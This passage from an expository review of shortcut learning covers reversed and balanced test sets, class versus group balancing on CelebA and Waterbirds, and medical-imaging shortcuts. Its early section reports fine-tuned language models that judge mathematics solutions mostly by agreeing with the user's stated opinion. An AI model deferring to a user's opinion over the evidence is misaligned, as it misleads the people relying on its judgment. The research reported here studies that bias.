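Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six openly available language models, which means that they trained the existing models further on their own examples. They did this with two training losses, the quantities that training tries to reduce. One covered every token (word or piece of a word) in the example, and the other covered only the answer. For each loss, they trained on skewed data with p = 0.95 and separately on balanced data. These are the AUROC values, averaged over the six models:

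| Task and loss | Training data | Same-correlation | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, all tokens | Skewed | 0.961 | 0.563 | 0.062 |
| | Balanced | 0.707 | 0.703 | 0.688 |
| Mathematics, answer only | Skewed | 0.964 | 0.583 | 0.077 |
| | Balanced | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.791 |
| Occupation, all tokens | Skewed | 0.988 | 0.747 | 0.271 |
| | Balanced | 0.958 | 0.949 | 0.938 |
| Occupation, answer only | Skewed | 0.992 | 0.793 | 0.378 |
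| | Balanced | 0.956 | 0.950 | 0.945 |

A classifier that used only the attribute would have AUROCs of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05 on the three test sets. The mathematics models trained on skewed data come close to those scores. On the same-correlation set they score far higher than the models trained on balanced data, although they barely use the mathematics. The models trained on balanced data score almost the same on every set, as they should if the sets are equally hard.

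The formula for s applies to accuracy but not to AUROC, which compares pairs of examples and so depends on the attributes of both members of each pair. Matton and colleagues also report accuracy on the reversed sets. The models trained on skewed data were right on 5.9% and 6.4% of the mathematics solutions (all tokens and answer only) and on 29.2% and 38.6% of the biographies. The models trained on balanced data were right on 57.1% and 71.5% of the mathematics solutions and on 85.5% and 86.3% of the biographies.

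We can roughly estimate s from these numbers by rearranging the expression for the reversed set to get s = (c − reversed accuracy)/(c − (1 − p)). We don't know c, but it probably lies between the balanced-trained models' accuracy and 100%, since a model is most likely to ignore the attribute when the content is clear. If c is in that range, the mathematics models followed the user's opinion on 98–99% of the solutions. The occupation models followed gender on 70–75% of the biographies with the all-token loss and on 59–65% with the answer-only loss.

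#### Why harder tasks produce more shortcut use

A result that Matton and colleagues prove about their setting helps to explain the difference between the tasks. They assume that the content and the attribute are independent within each class, and that the classifier has learned the true probabilities of the training data. The classifier's log-odds are then the sum of two terms, one from the content and one from the attribute. The attribute's term is

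λ = log [P(attribute value | class 1) / P(attribute value | class 0)].

With proportions of 95% and 5%, the ratio is 19 or 1/19, so a misleading attribute produces a wrong answer unless the content favours the right label by more than 19 to 1. A description of someone's daily work might often provide evidence that strong. The mathematics models could seldom get such strong evidence from a solution, judging by the modest scores of the models trained on balanced data.

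In this model, s is the share of examples whose content falls short of 19 to 1 in either direction. Comparing test sets removes ordinary difficulty from the gap, but difficulty still affects how often the classifier relies on the shortcut. If researchers used blurrier photographs in all three test sets, the same classifier could show a larger gap. An estimate of s therefore describes a classifier on a particular pool of items and may not hold for an easier or harder pool.

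### Misleading backgrounds and unfamiliar ones

A reversed test set breaks the association between attribute and label while using attribute values that the classifier saw in training. Some researchers instead test with values it has never seen, such as birds in a desert, which also breaks the association but makes the images unfamiliar.

*When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compares shortcut use with ordinary difficulty. Hidayat placed handwritten digits on small photographs and gave each of the ten digits its own set of N backgrounds, so that the background alone identified the digit in training. One test used the same backgrounds but shuffled the sets among the digits. Another used backgrounds held back from training.

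With four backgrounds per digit, a single small network correctly classified 37.5% of the shuffled images and 45.7% of those with unseen backgrounds. An ensemble that averages the predictions of eight such networks scored 42.1% and 67.6%. The choice of test therefore changes the ensemble's score by 25.5 points.

Unlike a shuffled background, which points to a wrong digit, an unseen background points to no digit in particular, so the network has a better chance of using the digit itself. But an unfamiliar background could also confuse a network that had never relied on backgrounds. The first effect would raise accuracy and the second would lower it, and the unseen-background score doesn't show how large either is. The formula for s doesn't apply to this score either, because a network that used only the background would have no learned answer to give, and its accuracy would probably be near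 the chance level of 10%.

With a shuffled test, researchers can also look at which wrong answers the classifier gives. Hidayat measured how often the network predicted the digit paired with the image's background in training. With eight backgrounds per digit, a single network classified 71.3% of the images correctly and predicted the background's digit on 26.9%. The ensemble classified 88.4% correctly and predicted the background's digit on 16.3%.

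This measure needs a baseline. The ensemble was wrong on only 11.6% of the images, so it must have correctly named the background's digit on at least 4.7% of all the images. Some digits must therefore have kept their own backgrounds in the shuffle. Even a network that read every digit perfectly would "follow" the background on those images, so only the excess over that network's rate is evidence of a shortcut.

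Testing on a completely different dataset changes even more at once. For models that answer questions about a text, *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found that the datasets used as outside tests vary greatly in how well they reveal reliance on known shortcuts. Shortcuts from the training data seem to work on some of these datasets too, so a model can score well by relying on those shortcuts. Models trained on two of the datasets, TriviaQA and SearchQA, lost about five times as much accuracy when the shortcuts were unavailable as a model trained on SQuAD, the usual training set.

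### Reference models, removed attributes and graded correlation

Even on a fixed pool of items, a low reversed score does not show the best score any model could have reached or where the shortcut came from. Researchers use three further controls to find out.

#### A model trained without the correlation

A reference model learns from data without the correlation, like the second CelebA model in the earlier example, but must otherwise match the model under test. On the reversed mathematics set, the models that Matton and colleagues trained on balanced data reached an AUROC of 0.791 with the answer-only loss and 0.688 with the all-token loss. Comparing a skewed model trained with one loss to a reference trained with the other would therefore misstate how much the shortcut lowers performance.

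Xiao and colleagues trained their reference network on objects with randomly chosen backgrounds. It scored 17.3 points higher than the ordinary network on random backgrounds and 22.3 points higher on a nine-class version of a reversed test, in which every class had the background of the next class on the list. The reference network's accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five test sets that contained the right object. It was less accurate than the ordinary network on the original photographs, as one would expect when the background helps.

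A model may also have had the shortcut before the experiment began. Matton and colleagues tested the six language models without any fine-tuning. In the mathematics task, the AUROC was 0.948 on the same-correlation set and 0.113 on the reversed set, so the models already tended to agree with the user. The occupation scores were much closer, at 0.814 and 0.762. A researcher who saw only the fine-tuned mathematics models might have attributed this tendency to the skewed training data, even though most of it was present before fine-tuning.

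#### A test with the attribute removed

A classifier may fail the reversed test because it never learned the core feature, or because it learned the feature but the attribute overrode it. Removing the attribute from the test examples helps distinguish these cases. When Matton and colleagues removed the user's opinion, the AUROC of their mathematics models trained on skewed data rose from 0.062 to 0.659 with the all-token loss and from 0.077 to 0.662 with the answer-only loss. In the occupation task, removing references to gender raised AUROC from 0.271 to 0.919 and from 0.378 to 0.942, respectively.

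The occupation models had evidently learned much about the work of attorneys and paralegals. The mathematics models had also learned something about correct solutions, but those trained on the answer alone scored well below the 0.791 of the models trained on balanced data. Some of that gap may come from the test itself, because its inputs contained no opinion and every training example had included one.

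Hidayat used a different version of this control, training a separate network on digits without backgrounds. That network reached about 94% accuracy, so the digits contain enough information for the task, but this result doesn't show what the networks trained with backgrounds had learned about digits.

The opposite test keeps only the attribute. Xiao and colleagues covered the objects with pieces of background, and networks trained on ordinary photographs named the right class 41.5–45.7% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The reference network trained on random backgrounds scored about 15%. This test shows that a network can use the background alone to classify an image, though it might not need to when the object is present.

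#### Training sets of graded correlation

If a classifier relies on the attribute, its reliance should grow as the training correlation gets stronger. Matton and colleagues trained at three strengths and tested each model on the reversed version of its own training distribution. The AUROC values were:

| Task and loss | p = 0.50 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, all tokens | 0.706 | 0.380 | 0.062 |
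| Mathematics, answer only | 0.783 | 0.585 | 0.077 |
| Occupation, all tokens | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.271 |
| Occupation, answer only | 0.950 | 0.837 | 0.378 |

At p = 0.75, the attribute shifts the odds by a factor of only 3. That was enough to cause errors on many of the mathematics answers, but most of the biographies contained stronger evidence. The decline from left to right overstates how much the models changed, because the test sets change too. The attribute misleads on 75% of the test examples at p = 0.75 and on 95% at p = 0.95. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would need to test all the models on one common set.

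*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) avoids this problem with a paired comparison. It trains classifiers on three datasets with different correlations, then uses an image generator to flip the suspected attribute in each photograph of a balanced test set. The change in a classifier's confidence between a photograph and its flipped copy measures its reliance on that attribute. The result depends on the generator changing nothing else.

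Whether a network learns a shortcut depends on more than the strength of the correlation. In Hidayat's experiment, the background always identified the digit in training, but more backgrounds per digit gave the network more to memorise. Of the numbers tested, 8 backgrounds per digit was the smallest at which a single network exceeded 50% accuracy on the shuffled test, and 32 was the smallest at which it exceeded 90%.

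### Encoding an attribute and using it

Researchers sometimes look for a shortcut inside the network instead, by training a second, simple model to predict the attribute from the network's internal representation of an image. If this works, the network *encodes* the attribute, but it may not use the attribute for its answers.

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) studied this difference with chest X-rays. The model had to detect an effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the possible shortcut was the patient's age. Older patients are more likely to have some diseases, so using age is not always a mistake. Brown and colleagues therefore count an effect of age as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance.

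Their measure of unfairness, called separation, is based on how the model's error rates change with age. They estimate this change separately for patients with and without an effusion, then average the sizes of the two slopes. A value of 0 means no steady change with age, and 0.01 corresponds to a difference of about 10.5% per decade of life.

The team made two further training sets by dropping patients from the original one. To strengthen the correlation, it preferentially dropped older patients without an effusion and younger patients with one. The balanced set came from a similar rule that evened out the ages. Brown and colleagues report these figures for ordinary models:

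| Training set | X-rays | Mean age with / without effusion | AUROC | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65,394 | 51.3 / 48.2 | 0.882 | 0.011 |
| Biased | 55,634 | 55.8 / 44.6 | 0.901 | 0.040 |
| Balanced | 61,029 | 50.1 / 50.0 | 0.883 | 0.002 |

The biased model had the highest AUROC only on test data with the same bias. It did worse on the other test sets, so the apparent improvement was spurious. Balancing the ages made the model much fairer without lowering AUROC.

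These comparisons don't show that the age information inside the model caused the unfairness. To test that, the team gave each network a second task, predicting age, and varied how strongly this task influenced training. A positive influence made the network encode age more precisely, and a negative one pushed age information out. The team trained five models at each of 25 settings, for a total of 125 models per training set. They then measured how well a simple model could predict age from each network's representation and checked whether networks that encoded age more strongly were also less fair.

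With the biased training set, the error in predicting age was clearly related to the separation. Their rank correlation was −0.668, where a negative value means that weaker encoding of age went with fairer results. The correlation was −0.224 for the original set, which is small but statistically significant, and 0.116 for the balanced set, which could easily be chance.

The most direct evidence that encoding age differs from using it comes from comparing models that encoded age equally well. Among models whose age predictions were off by 8.5 to 9.5 years on average, those trained on balanced data had a mean separation of 0.0016, or a performance difference of about 1.6% per decade of age, while those trained on biased data had a mean separation of 0.0384, or about 47% per decade. The presence of age information therefore wasn't enough to identify which models depended on it.

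A second application, to photographs of skin conditions, had all the usual signs of a shortcut. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and it missed acne more often in older patients. But changing how much age information the network encoded had no systematic effect on fairness (correlation −0.177, p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues suggest that acne may look different in older patients, or that there were too few examples of it, which would make this a case of ordinary difficulty. A weak shortcut remains possible because the p-value is close to the usual limit of 0.05.

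The team also checked the method on digits with a red or green square, using known correlations between colour and label. The method detected a shortcut in all 50 experiments with a strong correlation and in 3 of 50 with a weak one, about as many false alarms as a 5% threshold should give. It doesn't measure how large a shortcut's effect is, and it requires training many models, which comparing test sets does not.

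### Three test distributions in medical imaging

Müller and Berens (2026) compared methods of preventing shortcuts on several test distributions in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. In each of three tasks, a spurious attribute agreed with the label in 95% of the training examples. The first task was to sort handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9, and the attribute was stroke thickness. The second was to detect an effusion in chest X-rays, and the attribute was the patient's sex. The third was to detect drusen, which are deposits under the retina, in eye scans, and the attribute was an artificial filter that the team had added.

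The study's "inverted" test set is a reversed set. Its "original" test set is the one that came with each dataset. The table shows AUROC in percent for ordinary training and for rebalancing, in which the team repeated examples from the rare groups:

| Task and attribute | Training | Original | Balanced | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, stroke thickness | Ordinary | 96 | 95 | 88 |
| | Rebalanced | 98 | 97 | 97 |
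| Effusion, sex | Ordinary | 79 | 79 | 46 |
| | Rebalanced | 88 | 88 | 84 |
| Drusen, filter | Ordinary | 99 | 92 | 74 |
| | Rebalanced | 99 | 96 | 90 |

The original set is not a same-correlation set, though it is easy to mistake for one. None of the original eye scans has the filter, for example, so the gap between the original and inverted scores doesn't mean what it does in the formula. In the effusion task, the scores of 79 on both the original and balanced sets don't mean that the model ignored sex. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024), included a true same-correlation set. It used a larger network trained on the same X-ray collection, also with 95% agreement. The ordinary model scored 98.5 on the same-correlation set, 80.5 on the balanced set and 45.8 on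 the inverted one.

The ordinary model's AUROC of 46 is close to chance, but its balanced score rules out guessing. In an inverted set with 95% disagreement, sex predicts the wrong label for both patients in about 90% of the pairs that AUROC compares (0.95 × 0.95), so a model that used sex alone would score 5. The ordinary model evidently also detected signs of an effusion, which roughly cancelled out the misleading evidence from sex.

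The benchmark also supports the distinction between encoding an attribute and using it. In the digit task, the team predicted stroke thickness from the part of the network's representation used to classify the digits. They were right 80% of the time after ordinary training and 84% after rebalancing. The rebalanced network encoded the attribute at least as well, yet its inverted score was nine points higher. Adding a penalty for statistical dependence between the label and attribute parts of the representation reduced the accuracy of the thickness prediction from 84% to 52%, close to guessing. The penalty raised the inverted score by only one more point in the digit task, but by eight points for drusen, from 90 to 98.

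Müller and Berens varied the training correlation but kept the inverted test the same, which avoids the problem of a changing test set described above. In the digit task, the preventive methods had no substantial advantage over ordinary training until agreement exceeded 85%. At 98%, the best of them were 25 to 30 points ahead. In the X-ray task, several methods already helped at 70–85%. The level at which a correlation becomes harmful can therefore differ between tasks, depending on how easily the network can detect the attribute and the core feature.

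Each of these tests reverses one attribute, but *MIMM-X* (2025) includes an X-ray experiment in which both sex and age were correlated with the label in training. Most of the methods it compares scored close to 50% on the inverted test set. That score doesn't show whether a model relied on sex, age or both. Further test sets that reverse one attribute and keep the other balanced would be needed to tell.

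## What does a 1:1 class ratio change, and what does it leave in place?

A 1:1 class ratio changes how often each label occurs, but not how the spurious attribute is distributed within each class. In the invented bird collection, balancing waterbirds and landbirds lowered the background rule's accuracy only from 96% to 94%. In CelebA, where the label is hair colour and the attribute is gender, balancing the classes makes gender a more useful clue to the label.

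### Equal classes in CelebA

CelebA's training set has 24,267 photographs of people with blond hair and 138,503 of people without. Suppose a researcher discards photographs at random from the larger class until both classes have 24,267. On average, the result is:

| | Women | Men | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 | 5.7% |
| Not blond, before the cut | 71,629 | 66,874 | 48.3% |
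| Not blond, after the cut | 12,550 | 11,717 | 48.3% |

The share of men in each class stays the same, because a random cut removes women and men at the same rate. But the share of blond people rises from 24.2% to 64.6% among women and from 2.0% to 10.6% among men, which widens the gap between women and men from 22 to 54 percentage points.

Before the cut, a classifier given only a person's gender could do no better than predict "not blond" every time, since most of the women weren't blond either. After the cut, it can predict "blond" for women and "not blond" for men and be right on 71% of the photographs, compared with 50% if it ignores gender.

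Whether the correlation itself has grown depends on how researchers measure it:

| Measure | Before the cut | After the cut | Value if gender and hair colour were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's blond rate minus men's | 22 points | 54 points | 0 |
| Women's blond rate divided by men's | 11.9 | 6.1 | 1 |
| Odds ratio | 15.4 | 15.4 | 1 |

The odds ratio is (22,880 × 66,874)/(1,387 × 71,629). The cut multiplies 66,874 and 71,629 by the same factor, which cancels out, so the odds ratio is the safest of the three measures for comparing a dataset before and after class balancing.

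Class balancing does change some published measures. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the logarithm of the ratio in the second row, so class balancing would make CelebA look less biased. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides an attribute's frequency within a class by its frequency in the whole dataset, P(A|Y)/P(A), and reports the largest value. Class balancing lowers this value from 3.67 to about 1.9 for Waterbirds, although 95% of each kind of bird still has its usual background. For CelebA, it raises the value from 1.62 to 1.79.

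#### Why accuracy on blond men can rise anyway

Under the assumptions behind Matton and colleagues' log-odds formula, a classifier starts from the odds of blond hair for the person's gender and adjusts them according to the hair. Before the cut, the starting odds are 48 to 1 against blond for a man and about 3 to 1 against for a woman. After it, they are 8.4 to 1 against for a man and 1.8 to 1 in favour for a woman.

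With a 1:1 class ratio, the classifier can label a blond man correctly from much weaker evidence in his hair, but that evidence must still be 15.4 times as strong as it would for a woman. Class balancing can therefore raise accuracy on blond men, the smallest group, without making the classifier rely less on gender. It will probably also cause more mistakes on women who aren't blond.

### Balancing that removes the correlation

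With group balance, half of the women and half of the men are blond, so the odds ratio is 1. But group balance keeps only 5,548 photographs, compared with 48,534 for class balance.

Joint balance also brings the odds ratio to 1, but it keeps every photograph and gives it a weight of P(Y)P(A)/P(Y, A), the reciprocal of the quantity P(A|Y)/P(A) that Dharmasiri and colleagues use. Blond people make up 14.9% of the training set, men 41.9% and blond men 0.852%, so a blond man gets a weight of 0.149 × 0.419 / 0.00852, or about 7.3. The 1,387 blond men then count as about 10,180, which is 14.9% of all the men. Blond women get a weight of 0.62, which lowers their share of the women to 14.9% too. Gender no longer helps to predict hair colour, even though the classes are still unequal at 5.7 to 1. Whether a model trained on the reweighted data would ignore gender also depends on how the data came about.

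Equalising only the attribute has the same weakness as equalising only the label. If a researcher sampled equal numbers of women and men, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men would still be blond. Tan and colleagues work with text from several sources, such as clinical notes from two hospitals, and fill every training batch with equal numbers of examples from each source. One hospital's notes can still mention drug abuse more often than the other's, so they control that correlation separately when they build their training and test sets. They also point out that a model can fail when this correlation changes, even if both the labels and the sources are balanced.

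### What equal classes are good for

On the original CelebA data, a classifier that always answers "not blond" is right 85% of the time, but with equal classes it is right only 50% of the time. Every two-class test with equal classes has this chance level, so researchers can compare accuracies on datasets whose original class ratios differ. The previous section's formula for how often a classifier follows the attribute also requires equal classes.

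Balancing the classes in training stops the classifier from gaining accuracy just by favouring the common label. This helps when the rare class is the one that matters, whether or not the data contains a shortcut.

Researchers can correct for class imbalance in a test set without discarding examples by computing the accuracy on each class separately and averaging the two figures. On average, this gives the same result as discarding examples at random until the classes are equal. Worst-group accuracy needs no correction, because every group lies within a single class. Discarding test examples from the larger class only makes the accuracies of its groups less precise.

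### What equal classes distort

Some results, such as precision (the share of positive answers that are right), depend on how common each class is where people will use the classifier. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of blond people and wrongly calls 10% of the others blond. Its precision is 90% on a test set with equal classes, but 61% at CelebA's natural rate of 14.9% blond, because there are many more non-blond people to misclassify. If the positive class were a disease that affected 1% of patients, the precision would be about 8%.

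Training on equal classes also affects calibration, which is how well a classifier's stated probabilities match actual frequencies. A classifier that has learned the probabilities of a 1:1 training set treats blond hair as far more common than it is. To correct this, a researcher can multiply the odds it gives by the real class odds:

real odds = stated odds × P(blond)/P(not blond)

For CelebA, the factor is 24,267/138,503, or about 0.175. A predicted probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which the factor reduces to 0.70 to 1, or 41%. The decision threshold also rises from 50% to 85% if the researcher wants to call someone blond only when this is more likely than not in the original data.

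This correction assumes that each class looks the same in deployment as in training, including its mix of women and men. If the share of men among blond people differs, adjusting the class odds won't fix the probabilities, because the link the classifier learned between gender and hair color will be wrong too.

### Removing, repeating and weighting examples

Researchers can reach a 1:1 ratio in three ways. *Subsampling* removes examples from the larger class once, before training starts. *Resampling* keeps every example but changes how often the classifier sees each one. Each draw picks a label with equal probability and then an example with that label, so examples from the smaller class repeat more often. *Loss weighting* shows every example equally often but multiplies the error on the smaller class by the class ratio, which is 5.7 for CelebA.

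Papers use different names for these methods. LaBonte and colleagues call the three methods subsetting, upsampling and upweighting, while Youbi Idrissi and colleagues use "reweighting" for resampling. All three methods can also balance groups instead of classes, if the dataset records the attribute.

Resampling and loss weighting are equivalent on average, since drawing an example twice as often has the same expected effect as doubling its weight. Subsampling produces the same class ratio with fewer distinct examples, and the difference is large when researchers balance groups. If a program draws 162,770 photographs evenly across CelebA's groups, matching the size of the training set, each photograph of a blond man appears about 29 times, and more than half of the photographs of women who aren't blond never appear. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues note that resampling therefore resembles subsampling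 if training stops early. If training continues, the classifier eventually sees most of the large groups, but by then it has seen each photograph of a blond man hundreds of times.

### The 2021 comparison on four datasets

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared these methods on the four datasets researchers used most. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times. They chose the best combination by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with recorded attributes, and this way of choosing greatly affects the results. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues proposed, keeps moving weight to the groups with the highest current error.

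| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Class subsampling | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 |
| Class resampling | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group resampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Both kinds of group balancing did better than both kinds of class balancing on every dataset. On three of the four datasets, they also roughly matched group DRO, a more complicated method. Group subsampling took about an eighth as long as group DRO per pass through the data (5 minutes against 39).

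MultiNLI's three classes were nearly equal in size from the start, with 68,622 to 68,897 sentence pairs each, but negation words are still correlated with contradiction. Of the pairs with a negation word, 76% are contradictions, compared with 30% of the pairs without one. A model trained in the ordinary way was right on only 67.6% of the worst group.

MultiNLI also shows how much these scores vary for other reasons. Class subsampling removes only 309 of its 206,175 pairs, too few to matter much, yet the score was 2.7 points lower than with ordinary training. The search over settings and random variation probably explain the difference. Given a difference of that size, the gains from class resampling on Waterbirds (0.6 points) and MultiNLI (0.4) are too small to count as evidence, and the 3.2-point gain on CelebA is weak evidence. The 6.2-point gain on CivilComments is more convincing.

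Group DRO's lead of more than eight points on MultiNLI is too large to dismiss in this way. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation words help classify only a small part of the data, and that balancing therefore discards or underuses many useful examples to remove a mild correlation.

They advised against class subsampling because it did worse than ordinary training on average. They attributed this to the random cut, which may remove most of a group that was already small. That explanation fits Waterbirds, but it fits CivilComments less well. If the only attribute is whether a comment mentions any identity group, all four CivilComments groups still have more than 11,500 comments after the cut.

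### Where the smallest group sits

In 2024, LaBonte and colleagues showed that the effect of class subsampling depends on which class contains the small group. In Waterbirds, the larger class, landbirds, contains a small group with water backgrounds. Cutting the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113 to match the number of waterbirds reduces this group from 184 images to about 56, and from 3.8% of the training set to 2.5%. Its share of the photographs with a water background falls from 15% to 5%, so the classifier has fewer examples in which water doesn't mean a waterbird.

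In CelebA, the small group, blond men, is in the smaller class. Cutting the larger class to a 1:1 ratio therefore keeps all 1,387 blond men and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. It removes only people who aren't blond, and because women and men are almost equally common among them, neither group becomes small. In their experiments, class subsampling lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and raised it on CelebA.

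Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had found almost no benefit from class subsampling on CelebA, but the two teams trained their models differently. LaBonte and colleagues used mostly standard settings and a newer image network, did not stop early, and trained on CelebA for about three times as many steps as usual. Their best result on CelebA was 74.1%, lower than the 79.7% that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues got from ordinary training with carefully chosen settings, so the settings can matter as much as the balancing method.

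#### Why resampling and weighting collapse

On CelebA and CivilComments, class resampling and loss weighting raised worst-group accuracy early in training, but the gain disappeared as training continued. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the small group in the smaller class. Resampling repeats that group's examples so often, and loss weighting gives them so much weight, that the classifier can memorise them.

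The class ratios are consistent with this. The ratio is 5.7 to 1 in CelebA and 7.8 to 1 in CivilComments, but 3.3 to 1 in Waterbirds, which had no such collapse. The earlier comparison is also consistent with it. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues allowed only settings with weak safeguards against overfitting, group resampling lost 12 points on average over the four datasets, but group subsampling lost only 1.5. Stopping early can prevent the collapse if the researcher knows when to stop.

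#### The mixture method

LaBonte and colleagues therefore combined subsampling with resampling. They cut the larger class to an intermediate ratio, then resampled the remaining examples so that both labels appeared equally often. At a ratio of 2:1, Waterbirds keeps 2,226 landbirds, about 111 of them on water, which is twice as many as after a cut to 1:1. Resampling then draws each waterbird twice as often as each landbird. Without the cut, it would have to draw each one 3.3 times as often.

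This method did better than the three simple ones on Waterbirds and CivilComments, reaching a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% at a 2:1 class ratio and 77.6% at 3:1, respectively. On CelebA it reduced the collapse, but subsampling alone still did better. Cutting the larger class to 1:1 does little harm there because CelebA's only small group is in the smaller class.

Even the best class balancing left differences between groups. LaBonte and colleagues measured the spread of examples in the network's internal representation. Within almost every class, the minority group was more spread out along its main direction than the majority group. They suggest that this may contribute to the minority group's lower accuracy, but they show only a correlation.

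### Varying the groups while the classes stay equal

The experiments so far change the class ratio and the group ratio together. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) separates them by keeping the classes equal in size and the amount of data constant, while varying the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups.

The team trained a network on one part of the data, then retrained only its last layer on a second, unseen part. Retraining clearly raised worst-group accuracy only when the second part had a better group ratio than the first. When its group ratio was worse, accuracy fell. The classes were equal in size throughout, so the class ratio can't explain these changes.

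The class ratio alone doesn't explain why retraining the last layer on class-balanced data helped on Waterbirds in earlier work. Hill and colleagues point out that the retraining data came from the Waterbirds validation set, where half of each kind of bird is on each background. Balancing the classes in that set also balances the groups, so the earlier result doesn't show that group balance is unnecessary.

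Class balancing can still help. On CelebA, ordinary training with loss weighting gave a poor classifier, but after its last layer was retrained on class-balanced data, it matched the best class-balanced classifier. Evidently the network's features still captured hair well enough, and the long training had harmed only how the last layer used them. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, also found that class-balanced sampling helped somewhat on CelebA, and that it helped much more when combined with their method's two penalties, one on overconfidence and one on moving too far from the original classifier.

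#### Random and group-balanced subsets

Dharmasiri and colleagues studied coresets, which are small subsets meant to replace a full training set. Their comparison includes two simple selection methods that make the classes as equal as the data allows. One then picks examples at random within each class, while the other also makes the groups as equal as possible without repeating examples. The researchers used the same number of training steps for every subset size.

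The table shows worst-group accuracy and the average number of minority-group photographs these selection rules produce. For CelebA, the count includes only blond men.

| Dataset and subset size | Minority photographs, random | Minority photographs, group-balanced | Worst-group accuracy, random | Worst-group accuracy, group-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 5% | 12 | 116 | 44.7% | 89.0% |
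| Waterbirds, 10% | 24 | 176 | 40.5% | 88.6% |
| Waterbirds, 40% | 96 | 240 | 58.2% | 83.3% |
| Waterbirds, 60% | 144 | 240 | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| CelebA, 5% | 233 | 1,387 | 47.2% | 83.3% |
| CelebA, 10% | 465 | 1,387 | 75.6% | 76.1% |
| CelebA, 40% | 1,387 | 1,387 | 58.9% | 71.1% |
| CelebA, 60% | 1,387 | 1,387 | 73.3% | 56.7% |

With 5% of Waterbirds, both subsets have about 240 photographs and equal classes, but the group-balanced one led to a worst-group accuracy 44 points higher. Average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.2%. The gain in worst-group accuracy shrinks in larger subsets because there are only 240 minority photographs to choose from. At 60%, the group-balanced subset has 2,877 photographs, and its groups are far from equal in size.

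Variation between training runs is a more likely cause of the lower accuracy in the last row than harm from group balance. At 40% and 60%, both CelebA subsets contain every blond person in the training set and differ only among the people who aren't blond, who are 50% women in one subset and 52% in the other. Such a small change can't plausibly raise accuracy by 12 points at one size and lower it by 17 at the other. The paper's tables give no error bars for these scores. The 36-point difference at 5% is about twice as large as the biggest of these unexplained differences, and the two subsets really do differ at that size.

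Dharmasiri and colleagues also built group-balanced subsets from the examples that were hardest for a first classifier. When the subsets were small, worst-group accuracy was similar to or lower than with random group-balanced subsets of the same group sizes. Difficult examples include mislabelled ones, which Waterbirds is known to contain, and a small subset has few correctly labelled examples to outweigh them.

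Equal groups aren't always the best choice either. In the experiments by Hill and colleagues, worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied one subgroup's share of the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A chest X-ray model's accuracy on older patients barely changed with their share of the training data. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training data included none from that source. These experiments change how common an attribute is, which is separate from its correlation with the label, but group balancing usually changes both.

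### Newer methods and missing groups

When the attribute is not recorded, some newer methods try to infer the groups. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flags examples that seem to go against the spurious correlation and gives them more weight. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, although the method flagged about twice as many examples as the minority groups contain. Accuracy on the majority groups fell by one to two points. This is a single run on one dataset, so it shows only that rough guesses about the groups can be enough to improve worst-group accuracy.

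*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) gives each example its own weight. Birds on an unusual background get high weights, but some birds on their usual background also get them if the scene is hard to classify as land or water. The paper's method had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA among the compared methods that use group labels only for validation.

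Resampling is no longer the strongest method in recent comparisons. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 69.1% for ordinary training, 77.7% for resampling and 91.2% for the paper's own method. The first two figures come from an earlier benchmark, so differences in settings may account for part of the gap. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues reached 89.1% with group subsampling, which is much closer to the new result.

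No balancing method can fill an empty group, because the group has no examples to repeat or give more weight to. Park and colleagues tested this with coloured digits, where colour was the spurious attribute. When colour and label agreed in 95% of the training data, resampling raised worst-group accuracy from 10.1% to 70.7%. In another training set, which lacked one combination of label and colour, ordinary training reached 9.7% and resampling only 16.3%, with a standard deviation of 13 points between runs.

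## Where should the validation data come from?

Researchers usually try several training settings, save the network at several points during training, and keep the version that does best on the validation set. The validation data therefore help determine how much the final model relies on a shortcut.

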